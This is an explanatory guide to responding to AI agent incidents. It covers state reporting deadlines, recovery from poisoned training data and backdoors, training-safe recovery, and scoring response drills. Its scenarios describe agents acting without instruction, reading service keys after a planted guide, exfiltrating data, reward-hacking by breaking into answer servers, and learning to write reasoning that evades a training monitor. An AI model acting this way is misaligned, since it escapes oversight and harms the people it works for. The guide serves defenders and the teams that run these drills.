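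| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or knows facts that give it reason to believe so | 72 hours, the state's AI office, DIGIT |
| Both state laws, urgent cases | Same dates | The developer finds that such an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, police or another suitable authority |
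| UK data protection | In force | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours where feasible, Information Commissioner's Office |

The Californian triggers come from the text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The New York State Senate publishes the New York statute. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) summarises the state's explanation of the second trigger and adds that the 24-hour warning does not replace the 72-hour report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms the 24-hour rule. The British deadline comes from IBTimes UK's *What To Do After a Cyberattack*.

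Other laws may add further duties. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU AI Act has separate rules on serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. A company that sells in Europe should add them from the current legal text.

New York's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the location of a company's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies, and that a business does not become a developer just by buying an ordinary AI application. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

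"Critical safety incident" is a much narrower term than "control incident". It includes loss of control of a frontier model or theft of a model's weights, if either causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law separately defines catastrophic risk, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident can also qualify without injury if a model, outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

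Published accounts of the Hugging Face attack mention no injuries, so an exercise based on it might never trigger the state deadlines. A team that practised only on such cases would get no experience with those deadlines.

### Several clocks in one incident

The following scenario adds an injury. A frontier developer in California has customers in New York and Britain. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event | What it starts | Due |
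|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 08:00 | An agent starts a conveyor belt in a New York warehouse and breaks a worker's wrist | Nothing yet, as the developer doesn't know | |
| Monday, 14:00 | The warehouse telephones the developer; the cause is unclear | Perhaps New York's 72 hours | Thursday, 14:00 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Logs show that the agent acted without instruction | New York's 72 hours, if not already running; California's 15 days | Friday, 09:00; 17 March |
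| Tuesday, 11:00 | Engineers find that the agent has scheduled commands for other belts | The 24-hour warning | Wednesday, 11:00 |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | Investigators find that the agent sent British customers' personal data to an outside server | The UK's 72 hours | Saturday, 16:00 |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Executives formally classify the event as a critical safety incident | Nothing new | |

If the team counted New York's 72 hours from the executives' decision, it would plan to report by Sunday at 10:00 and miss Friday's deadline by 49 hours. Delaying the classification would not extend the deadline, because the 72 hours also start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

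People could disagree about whether that moment came on Monday or Tuesday. Controllers can ask a lawyer and an engineer to write down separately when they think each clock started. If their answers differ, the company should count from the earlier time.

A legal deadline can also be far too late for safety. The warehouse needs a telephone call within minutes of the discovery on Tuesday at 11:00, so staff can switch off the other belts. A team that never calls the warehouse fails the exercise, even if it meets the legal deadline by sending the authorities a correct notice 20 hours later.

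For each notice, observers record when the triggering fact was available, when someone recognised it as a trigger, when the draft was ready, when the last person approved it and when the recipient confirmed that it made sense. If the draft took 20 minutes and approval took nine hours, faster writing won't help much. Notices go to the exercise controllers, never to the state's real reporting portal.

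Participants in the drill can complete California's reporting form, which must record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. After they submit it, controllers can reveal that the agent had also started a belt in a second warehouse. Both states let developers amend their reports, so participants should then correct the original.

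The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the concern is reasonable because a rushed explanation may be wrong. The right to amend a report addresses much of this concern, since the first version can stick to confirmed facts and leave the cause open. The forum also cautions that a duty to report incidents does not replace the ability to respond to them.

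### Victims, government and the public

The key practices go further than the state laws because they don't depend on injury. National Law Review summarises them as advising operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Notification delays reached 84 days in 2026, so this part of the response is worth testing separately.

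Controllers can hide four affected organisations in the evidence: the target, a cloud customer whose server the agent used to reach the target, a supplier that received a file, and a company whose stolen password appears once in the logs. The team has to find all four and say what each needs to do. Before sharing the transcripts, it also has to remove other people's passwords and personal data. If it removes too much, the recipients can no longer match the agent's actions to their own logs.

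When companies notify government, the agencies put legally required reports first, including any owed to CISA. They then invite companies to share details of control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. A voluntary report should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, because listing only the compromised machines would make the event look like any other intrusion. More of this reporting may become compulsory. The Vanguard USA notes that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

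The agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Filing a report with a state doesn't inform the public, because both California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York plans annual reports from 2028. The company must therefore decide separately about a public statement, and it may have good reason to wait a few hours if the statement would reveal a weakness that a victim has not yet fixed.

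Controllers might disrupt that plan by having a journalist call the press officer and name a victim the company has not yet been able to reach. The press officer should alert the incident leader without denying the incident or confirming the name. The leader should then try to reach the victim at once by any available route, because otherwise the victim may learn about the breach from the news.

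## Restoring trusted operation

The leader who must approve a restart will usually hear first that the service is running again, which only means that it answers requests. OpenAI rebuilt its package service within hours on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within three days. Before anyone can trust a service again, staff have to show what they restored, that they removed the cause, and that the controls would stop a repeat.

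SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* argues that having a backup and a written plan doesn't prove that a company can recover its ordinary computer systems. It calls for a record of which copy passed its checks, where staff tested it and what the results were. Such a record matters even more for an AI system, because a compromised model can keep giving good answers to almost every request.

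Checking systems before restoring them takes time, so a company has to know which services can wait. SC Media's *Define a Minimum Viable Business for disaster recovery* recommends that business leaders rank services before an incident and that the security chief judge whether each one is safe to restore. Otherwise, it warns, a company "may restore compromise faster than it restores operations". A coding agent would probably rank low, since developers can fix bugs themselves for a week.

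### Recovery in order

For the coding agent in the model exercise, recovery could go as follows:

1. **Find the last verified baseline.** This is a copy of the weights, code, data and settings that staff have checked and trust as a starting point. NIST, NSA and CISA list clean recovery baselines under preparation, because a team can't make one after the damage. A matching hash can't show that the copy was clean when staff saved it.
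2. **Rebuild the environments.** Engineers build a new server from the baseline instead of cleaning the old one. They also rebuild any programs that the compromised server produced.
3. **Replace the credentials.** The old keys should have stopped working during containment. Engineers issue new ones only after the rebuild, since anything still hidden in the old environment could read them.
4. **Check the weights, data, memory and tools.** The planted guide may survive in the search index or in another agent's saved notes. A tool's settings may still point to an address that an attacker chose.
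5. **Repair the cause.** The company closes the former contractor's account, removes the agent's permission to read service keys and blocks uploads to the supplier.
6. **Test the repair and the controls.**
7. **Return to work in stages.**
8. **Record the remaining risk and who accepts it.**

A company is most likely to do too little at the repair step. An engineer could add "never read service keys" to the agent's instructions in a minute, and the agent would probably obey most of the time. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance for organisations that test AI agents, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Removing the agent's permission to read the keys prevents it from reading them, whatever instructions a planted document contains.

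Investigators sometimes cannot identify a single cause. Microsoft notes in its advice on AI incidents that bad behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's request. The team then has to fix each factor it can identify and record its uncertainty about the rest, because waiting for certainty could keep the service offline indefinitely.

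### When a rollback restores the fault

Rolling back to an older model works only if it was saved before the contamination. Suppose a company trains its support model further each month on recent customer conversations and saves a checkpoint on the first.

| Date | Event | Checkpoint saved that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Routine training | Clean |
| 12 March | Somebody slips 300 poisoned examples into the training data | None |
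| 1 April | First training on the poisoned data | Contaminated |
| 1 May | Routine training | Contaminated |
| 1 June | Routine training | Contaminated |
| 20 June | A customer reports that the model recommends a fraudulent website | None |

The team needs to restore the copy of 1 March, which predates the poisoned examples. A hurried team would restore the copy of 1 June because it is the newest one from before the complaint, but the poisoned examples had been in the data for 81 days by then. If the fault is rare, a model restored from the June copy might behave well for weeks, and everyone would think the rollback had worked. The team also has to remove the poisoned examples before it trains the March copy further, or the next round of training will bring the fault back.

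The date of contamination may be hard to find because an attacker can contaminate training data without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It let users get past the model's safety rules. A developer's access logs would show only a normal download on the day such text arrived. If investigators can narrow the date only to a period of several weeks, the team should choose a checkpoint from before that period and accept the loss of the later training.

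A rollback also doesn't repair what the model has already produced. In an invented scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a company discovers after nine months that its coding agent has been adding security holes to its customers' software. Replacing the agent stops it from adding more, but every program it changed in those nine months is now suspect. A recovery plan therefore needs a list of where the model's output went, including any training data it wrote for other models.

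A drill can use a small model to test the choice of checkpoint with little compute. Controllers give the team five checkpoints, a log of the training data and the date when someone first noticed a fault. The contamination happened two checkpoints before that date, and one file has a misleading name. The team has to choose a checkpoint and use the log to justify the choice. It then continues training from that checkpoint, so controllers can check whether the team remembered to clean the data.

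### Four compromises compared

How much the team has to replace depends on what the attacker could change.

| Compromise | Where to restart from | Main repair | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Same weights, with environments from before the first misuse | Replace the key and remove whatever the thief created with it | Accounts or copied data that the logs missed |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Same weights, with a copy of the store from before the edit | Remove the document from the store, the index and agents' memories | Other planted documents with different wording |
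| Poisoned training data | A checkpoint from before the first training on that data | Clean the data and train again | Poisoned examples that nobody found |
| Suspected backdoor in the weights | A checkpoint with a known history, or a different model | Train again from that checkpoint, or replace the model | An unknown trigger in the new model too |

**A stolen credential** usually has the clearest repair. Google Cloud tells customers to disable a service account that may be compromised, along with its keys, and to delete any resources that unauthorised accounts created. Google Cloud's activity records show when each key was last used. Customers remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the running instance it belongs to, so they should copy the evidence from that instance first.

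The team can leave the weights alone only if the stolen key could not be used to change them. A thief who could write to the checkpoint folder or the training data may also have caused one of the other compromises. Investigators should check which permissions the key had on the day it was stolen, since somebody may have narrowed them during containment.

Poisoning a retrieval store doesn't change the model, so the company can often reopen within a day. Finding everything the planted document influenced is harder. If six coding agents read a planted guide and one saved a summary in its memory, deleting the guide leaves the summary behind. Staff therefore have to test the search index and also search the agents' notes for the document's distinctive phrases.

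**Poisoned training data** takes longer because the team has to find examples that look ordinary. Anthropic researchers, whose work Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The required number barely grew with model size. That may not hold for the largest models, which are bigger than any in the experiment, but it suggests that a huge training set may not dilute the effect of a few poisoned documents.

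If a collection of one billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, staff would have to check about 12 million at random for a 95% chance of coming across even one. They would then have to recognise it, and 249 others might remain. Random checks are therefore a poor way to clean a large dataset. Records of where each document came from are more useful, because staff who find one poisoned document can remove everything from the same source.

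If a company rents its model, it can replace its own keys and clean its own documents, but it can't inspect the weights or the training data. It has to rely on the vendor's evidence about them or switch models. NIST's guidance on incidents that involve models and training data is still at the planning stage, according to MeriTalk, so customers and vendors have no common US standard for what that evidence should include.

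### How far tests can show that a model is clean

Some tampering is fairly easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable, and ordinary performance tests will usually reveal those. They also expect standard evaluations to catch a model that is politically biased in all its answers. A **backdoor** is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

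Testers who examine only a model's answers have to guess the trigger. If it consists of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10 quadrillion possible combinations, which would take more than 300 years to try at a million tests a second. An attacker can also require two conditions at once, such as a phrase and the name of a particular company. A developer who never tests with that company's files would never see the harmful behaviour.

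Other tests look inside the model for unusual patterns in its weights or calculations, so testers don't need to guess the exact words. They still make two kinds of mistake. Take an invented scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The value of its result depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand:

- In routine screening, perhaps one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would flag about 50 clean models for each bad one, so a flag on its own would be weak evidence.
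- After a break-in, investigators might put the chance of a backdoor at 20%. A flag would raise it to about 82%, and a pass would lower it to about 2.6%.

A 2.6% chance of a backdoor may be tolerable in a model that drafts marketing emails, but it would not be in one that controls a power station. The true chance may also be higher, because testers usually measure a scanner on backdoors that they or other researchers planted. An attacker who has the same scanner can keep changing the backdoor until the scanner misses it. The tampering exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose would give more realistic detection rates, since the attackers would be trying to avoid discovery. Each test set should also include untouched models so that testers can measure the rate of false alarms.

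A team may not be able to tell whether it has removed a backdoor. It can train the model further on good examples, but if none of them contain the trigger, the training may do little to change the hidden behaviour. If testers know the trigger, they can train against it and confirm that the model no longer responds. They still won't know whether they removed the behaviour or only taught the model to ignore that one trigger, so they should also test variations of it.

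Banerjee and Aarne conclude that developers may never be certain of a model's integrity, and they recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions. This is sensible as long as the monitor isn't a copy of the suspect model. Retraining from scratch on data with a known history gives better grounds for trust than any scan of the old weights, but it may be too expensive for a large model. A company that can't afford it has to give the suspect model less access or stop using it.

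### The recovery practice of October 2026

The recovery stage of the October guidance has one key practice, verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. According to National Law Review, developers should rebuild from verified baselines of the weights, harness code, container images and tool settings. They should fix or report every weakness the agent exploited. Before the restart, they should check that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms, permission limits and lists of allowed network addresses all work.

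A control needs to be tested on both what it should block and what it should allow. An engineer can sign in with the agent's account and try to reach an address that isn't on the allowlist. The gateway should refuse the connection and log the attempt. But it would also refuse if the whole network were down, so she has to check that an allowed address still works.

Developers should then check that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying its trajectory. In the coding agent's case, the key store would now refuse the request for the service key. If the replay ends there, developers won't learn whether the build server would have rejected the sign-in or the gateway would have blocked the upload. Controllers therefore have to replay each step separately, using a dummy key so that the agent's recorded actions can continue past the first refusal.

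A system can also pass an exact replay after a very narrow repair. If engineers have blocked only the internet address that the agent tried to reach, the system passes even though the agent could still contact any other address. The team should repeat the replay with a different address, another key and a reworded instruction.

Replaying recorded actions tests the controls but not the model, which may act differently next time. The team therefore also has to run the repaired agent on the original task many times in a replica environment, letting it choose its own actions.

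### Recovering from an incident during training

An incident during training needs extra care because the model may have learned from it. The key practices recommend "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes future bad behaviour harder to detect.

Many agents learn through **reinforcement learning**, in which software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent earns full marks by breaking into the server that holds the answers. If engineers close the security hole and resume training from the latest checkpoint, the model's weights will still reflect that reward. The agent can't use the old hole, but it may be more inclined to look for a new one. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the first rewarded break-in, remove those attempts from the training data and correct the scoring.

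OpenAI's rebuild of 5 July replaced only software, so it could not rule out that the main model had learned in training to leave notes for other agents. The timing of the later notes doesn't prove that the model had learned this.

Punishing the behaviour can make it harder to detect. If developers lower an agent's score whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, the agent can improve its score by behaving better or by writing reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, and the number of alerts falls in both cases.

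A second monitor that plays no part in training can help show whether a repair changed the agent's behavior or only taught it to evade the monitor used in training. Suppose both monitors flag 2% of runs before the repair. If the training monitor then flags 0.1% and the second still flags 1.8%, the agent has probably learned to evade the training monitor and is behaving much as before. If both fall to 0.1%, there is stronger evidence that the repair worked, though both monitors may have the same blind spot. The team should not train the model against the second monitor next, because that monitor would no longer be an independent check.

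CoSAI recommends using material from an incident in later training, including training on inputs designed to provoke failures. This can make a model more resistant to a known attack, but using all the material conflicts with training-safe recovery. A reasonable compromise is to reserve some of the incident records, and all the alerts from one monitor, for testing only. Engineers also have to keep those records out of the company's general document collection, because a later model might accidentally be trained on them.

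### How many clean runs are enough

A short repair test can miss a rare fault, just as investigators can miss one when they rerun an agent. An unrepaired agent that leaves its task in 2% of runs would still pass a 20-run test about two times in three.

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, an unrepaired system has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent runs. The team can choose *n* so that this chance is below 5%. For a fault rate of 2%, that takes 149 clean runs, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049, and rarer faults take many more.

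| Fault rate before the repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The chance that a repair worked depends on how likely it was to work before the test as well as on the test result, so passing doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that it worked. If engineers gave the repair a 10% chance of success before the test, and the only alternative was that it had changed nothing, there is still a 31% chance after 149 clean runs that the system is unrepaired.

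A partial repair can also pass. If the engineers reduced the fault rate from 2% to 0.5%, the agent would have a 47% chance of completing 149 clean runs, but a service with 100,000 runs a day would still produce about 500 faults daily. The team should decide beforehand what fault rate it can tolerate and base the number of test runs on that rate rather than on the original 2%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

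- **The team knows the old fault rate.** If it saw two faults in 100 runs, the true rate could be well below 2%. A rate of 0.5% would produce at least two faults in 100 runs about 9% of the time.
- **The runs are independent.** Suppose 2% of tasks always cause the fault and the others never do. A team that repeats ten randomly chosen tasks 15 times each has 150 runs but has really tested only ten tasks. An unrepaired agent would pass 82% of the time.
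- **The test recognises every fault.** If the checking software misses one fault in five, the team needs 186 clean runs instead of 149.
- **The team doesn't repeat the test until it passes.** An unrepaired agent that gets three attempts at the 149 runs has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of them.
- **The test resembles real use.** The tasks, tools, documents and memory have to vary as they do at work.

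A deliberately triggered fault violates the last assumption. Suppose a hidden phrase appears in 2% of customers' requests, and the model misbehaves whenever it reads the phrase. In daily use, the fault looks like a random 2% problem. But if the test requests don't contain the phrase, the fault never appears in the test, and an unrepaired model will pass 149 runs or any larger number. The same happens if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves well only then.

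When the team knows the trigger, it can test with the trigger present and needs far fewer runs. If the coding agent read the service key in 12% of isolated runs with the planted guide, 24 clean runs with the guide in place are enough to meet the 5% standard. Staff should do these runs in a replica after the repair, with the guide put back, because runs without it would not test the repair.

### Return in stages

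Testing cannot reproduce everything the agent will meet at work, so the company should restore its access gradually. Microsoft recommends a period of close watching after each stage of a repair, because one successful test proves less about an AI system than about an ordinary software patch. For the software company's 40 coding agents, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agents may do | When to move on |
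|---|---|---|
| Replica | Work on copied tasks with dummy keys | The controls work, and the agents complete the planned number of clean runs |
| Supervised work | Propose changes to real code, each of which a person must approve | 600 tasks without a fault |
| Limited independence | Make low-risk changes alone, but not to payment code | One month without an unexplained alert |
| Normal work | Do their former jobs with narrower permissions | |

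At 200 tasks a night, the supervised stage takes at least three nights, or 600 tasks. A fault that still affects 0.5% of tasks would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that time, assuming the tasks are independent and reviewers notice the fault. The company should also write down what would send the agents back a stage, because after weeks of delay managers may otherwise dismiss the first new alert as a false alarm.

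The nuclear industry has a stricter process for deciding when to restart. In 2021 NIST's own research reactor exceeded its fuel temperature limit, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, had to approve its restart. NIST submitted its root-cause findings and two sets of corrective actions, one for before the restart and one for after. AI developers generally approve their own restarts, but they could still divide corrective actions in this way. They should make any repairs needed to prevent a repeat of the incident before restarting, and can leave improvements such as a better dashboard until afterwards.

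The key practices also include documenting the decision to resume and the risk that developers have accepted. For the coding agents, the entry might read: "We don't know who used the contractor's account. An automatic check has covered all 34,000 documents in the store, but people have read only 900. An agent may encounter another planted instruction. The agents can't read service keys, and a person approves every change to payment code. The head of engineering accepts this risk until 30 April."

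The end date forces somebody to review the risk again. The named person should not be the engineer who made the repair. The head of engineering can accept a risk to the company's own code, but not a risk to the supplier whose test server received the uploaded file. If another upload is still possible, the company should tell the supplier before the restart so that the supplier can block the agents from the server.

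## Measuring performance in an exercise

Suppose the software company has run its coding-agent exercise for the first time. The on-call engineer is pleased that she stopped the agent within half an hour of the code reviewer's warning, but the analysts are less happy because the service key the agent had picked up worked for another 37 minutes. To measure the team's performance, the company first has to decide which moments to time and who records them.

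### Timestamps and response times

| Moment | Who records it | Time in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful or out-of-scope action | Controllers, from their hidden account | 02:10 |
| First signal that participants could see | Controllers | 09:00 |
| Recognition: somebody says or writes that the event needs a response | Participant, with an observer as a check | 09:12 |
| Stop order | Participant, with an observer as a check | 09:41 |
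| Containment: no further harmful action is possible | Controllers, from the receiving systems' logs | 11:33 |
| Return to trusted operation | The leader who approves the restart | Not reached by 16:00 |

Three response times follow from these:

- **Time to detect** = recognition − first out-of-scope action = 7 hours 2 minutes.
- **Time to contain** = containment − recognition = 2 hours 21 minutes.
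- **Time to restore** = return to trusted operation − containment = more than 4 hours 27 minutes.

Participants detected the incident 12 minutes after the first log reached them, but the rest of the time to detect had already passed overnight. Faster analysts could save at most 12 minutes, while an alert at 02:10 could save hours, so the company should report the two periods separately.

The agent's key worked until 10:18, so the team missed the planner's 30-minute limit for stopping the agent by 36 minutes. If the company stopped the containment clock at the stop order, it would instead record 29 minutes, just inside the limit. Other agents could still read the planted guide until staff isolated it at 11:33. Controllers should note beside the result that they held back the retrieval log until 11:10, so the team could not have traced the guide much sooner.

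The exercise ended before any restart, so observers should record the time to restore as "more than 4 hours 27 minutes" rather than leave it blank. Real recoveries can take weeks, so a one-day exercise can usually time only single steps, such as rebuilding a server.

People who report real incidents often confuse these moments. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined a public incident database and concluded that many reporters had probably entered the time to recover as the time to contain. One incident dated October 2014 had a recorded discovery time of six years, apparently because someone had entered the discovery date as the date of the incident.

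A formula can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) proposes a "responsiveness" score for defenders in simulated networks, defined as the gap between the attack start times reported by the attackers and the defenders. Defenders who noticed the attack a day late could still get a perfect score by working out the start time from the logs.

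Software can record many of the times. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) describes 25 exercises with 743 participants on a web platform that delivers the injects and collects data on what teams do. But people often recognise an incident while talking, before they click on anything, so the company still needs observers in the room.

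### What response times leave out

A team can respond quickly and still lose evidence or shut down the wrong service. The table adds five measures and shows how a team could score better on each one while responding worse.

| Measure | Result in the exercise | How it can improve on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 7 h 2 min | Staff declare an incident at every odd alert |
| Time to contain | 2 h 21 min | Staff put off recording that they have recognised an incident |
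| Time to restore | More than 4 h 27 min | Leaders skip checks before the restart |
| Harmful actions after the stop order | 3 | The engineer gives the order late, when the agent has almost finished |
| Share of required evidence recovered | 8 of 10 items | Staff leave the agent running while they copy files |
| Correct escalation | 5 of 6 events | Staff send everything to the incident leader |
| Unnecessary service loss | 90 minutes without the support chatbot | Staff leave suspect systems running |
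| Faults remaining after restart | Not measured | Testers look for fewer faults |

The three actions after the stop order came from a program the agent had started on the build server. The program repeated the controllers' harmless stand-in action at 09:50, 10:00 and 10:10, until an analyst withdrew the key. A low count of actions after the order can be misleading because an agent that has already copied everything has little left to do. Observers should therefore also count the harmful actions before the order.

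An escalation counts as correct if the right person receives the necessary facts in time to act. In this exercise, the help desk never told the analysts about the changed build settings. Staff also escalated one of the three false signals, and observers should record that escalation separately.

Service loss is unnecessary only if a narrower measure would have been safe given what the team knew. At 11:33, staff closed the whole document store, which also stopped the customer-support chatbot, even though they could already identify the planted guide from the retrieval log. If they had closed the store at 10:00, before anyone could identify the guide, observers should not have counted the outage against them.

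Cyber competitions already use some of these measures. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of scoring methods, found that organisers were increasingly measuring how well the defended operation kept working, as well as the usual detection rates. This makes it harder for a team to win by switching everything off.

Controllers can measure remaining faults by running a separate recovery drill with five planted faults and counting how many remain after the restart. They should keep the number secret from the team, because a team that knows there are five will stop looking after finding the fifth.

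### The ten signals

The times below run from each signal's appearance, when its 240-minute observation period began, not from the agent's action during the night.

| Signal | Minutes until somebody recognised it |
|---|---|
| Supplier's telephone call | 5 |
| Blocked network connection | 9 |
| Change to payment code | 12 |
| Planted guide in the retrieval log | 20 |
| Sign-in to the build server | 35 |
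| Service key read overnight | 60 |
| Contractor's edit to the guide | 90 |
| Changed build settings | Missed |
| Agent's incomplete summary | Missed |
| Gap in the harness log | Missed |

The mean time for the seven signals the team found is 33 minutes. This is a poor summary because it leaves out the three worst results, which are the signals the team missed. If the team had also missed the contractor's edit, the mean would have fallen to 23.5 minutes even though the team had performed worse.

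The median detection time for all ten signals is 47.5 minutes, halfway between the fifth and sixth results. This calculation assumes only that the missed signals would have taken longer than 60 minutes to find. Some software instead reports the time by which half the signals had been found, which is 35 minutes here, so the company should use the same rule every time. It should also report that the team missed 30% of the signals, because the median would be the same if the team had missed four instead of three.

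Companies make the same mistake with other security data. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* openly excludes software flaws that organisations never fixed, on the grounds that they can skew the results, so its figure describes only flaws that were fixed. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) instead keeps unfixed flaws in the calculation until the end of the study.

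### Survival analysis

That second approach is called survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until something happens. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In an exercise, a signal "survives" until someone recognises it. If observation ends before then, statisticians call the time *censored*, meaning they know only that it was longer than the observation period.

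*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) applies survival analysis to automatic detectors and describes two errors in handling censored cases, where observation ended before the event happened. Treating the event as if it had happened when observation ended makes survival times look too short. Dropping the case loses the information that the event had not happened by then.

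The usual calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, starts with 100% of signals undetected. Each time the team finds a signal, the method multiplies the current percentage by the share of signals under observation that remain undetected. For the ten signals, this gives 90% after 5 minutes, 80% after 9 and eventually 30% after 90, where it stays until minute 240. On average, a signal remained undetected for about 95 of its first 240 minutes. This average includes the three missed signals and must be reported with the 240-minute limit, because nobody knows how much longer they would have gone unnoticed.

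With equal observation periods, simple counting gives the same percentages. The method becomes useful when the periods differ. Suppose a controller accidentally explained the changed build settings 30 minutes after that signal appeared. Four signals had taken 20 minutes or less to find, so 60% had survived that long. Five signals now remain under observation:

- After 35 minutes, the team finds one of the five: 60% × 4/5 = 48% undetected.
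- After 60 minutes, it finds one of the remaining four: 48% × 3/4 = 36%.
- After 90 minutes, it finds one of the remaining three: 36% × 2/3 = 24%.

Counting the spoiled signal as a miss would give 30%, and dropping it would give 22%. The 24% estimate is fair only if the spoiled signal was no harder to find than the others. If controllers give hints whenever a team is struggling, they spoil the hardest signals and the estimate will be too favourable. Cyentia, a security research firm, works through a similar calculation by hand but advises using software, such as an Excel plug-in.

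### How little ten signals can prove

Even a perfect result would leave much uncertainty. Ten detections in ten independent tests are still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean runs after a repair. Thirty detections in thirty tests would lower the limit to about 10%.

The company's team missed three of ten signals, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The company can say that its team misses some signals, but not whether it misses one in ten or more than half.

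Both calculations assume that signals are independent, but signals within one exercise rarely are. The same few people handle them all, so one tired analyst can miss several, and a broken log feed can hide several at once. An early discovery also makes later ones more likely. Once the engineer knows that the agent is out of bounds, she will look at its sign-ins with more suspicion than she might on an ordinary day.

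*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) measured how much task completion clustered by team. The study covered 23 teams, mostly of students, over five tabletop sessions. Differences between teams accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether tasks were completed, on the scale of the study's statistical model.

If a company's shifts varied as much as the students did, giving ten signals to one shift would provide roughly as much information about its shifts in general as 3.6 independent signals (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). A perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of more than 50%. This estimate is rough because professional teams may differ from each other more or less than students do, but it suggests a company would learn more by giving two signals to each of five shifts than ten to one.

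### Scoring guides and observer agreement

Observers can read a time from a log, but they have to judge whether somebody escalated correctly or investigated an alert properly. A scoring guide describes in advance what earns each mark. For the blocked network connection, it might read:

- **2 points:** the engineer stops the agent and checks the gateway log for further attempts.
- **1 point:** she stops the agent but doesn't check the log.
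- **0 points:** she does neither.

Observers agree more closely about specific actions than about general quality. In *Assessing bystander first aid*, 19 ambulance workers watched eight filmed emergencies and rated the help that bystanders gave. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, agreement was 0.975 for control of bleeding and 0.570 for the overall quality of first aid. It is therefore better to ask observers whether a responder withdrew the key than whether containment was good.

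Specific questions can miss the reason for a failure, though. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) draws on more than 70 public-health exercises and recommends combining a checklist of actions with rating scales and open questions about causes. It also notes that observers usually watch individuals, while the conclusions are about the whole organisation. Before concluding that its monitoring has failed because one analyst didn't open an alert, a company should check whether a colleague would have opened it.

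Two observers should score at least part of the exercise independently. The percentage of scores on which they agree can exaggerate their agreement, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose both give full marks 90% of the time and zero otherwise. They would agree on 82% of scores by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance, so Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, three people classified the thinking required by emails, and the kappas for each pair ranged from about 0.56 to 0.68, which is moderate to substantial agreement.

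Training observers probably helps. In *Behavioural observation tool for patient involvement and collaboration in emergency care teams*, two clinicians had half a day of training and practised on two recorded scenarios before they scored 17 others. A company could have its observers practise on recordings of old exercises. Recordings also let a second observer score the same events later. But they capture private conversations, so participants should know who will see them and when the company will delete them.

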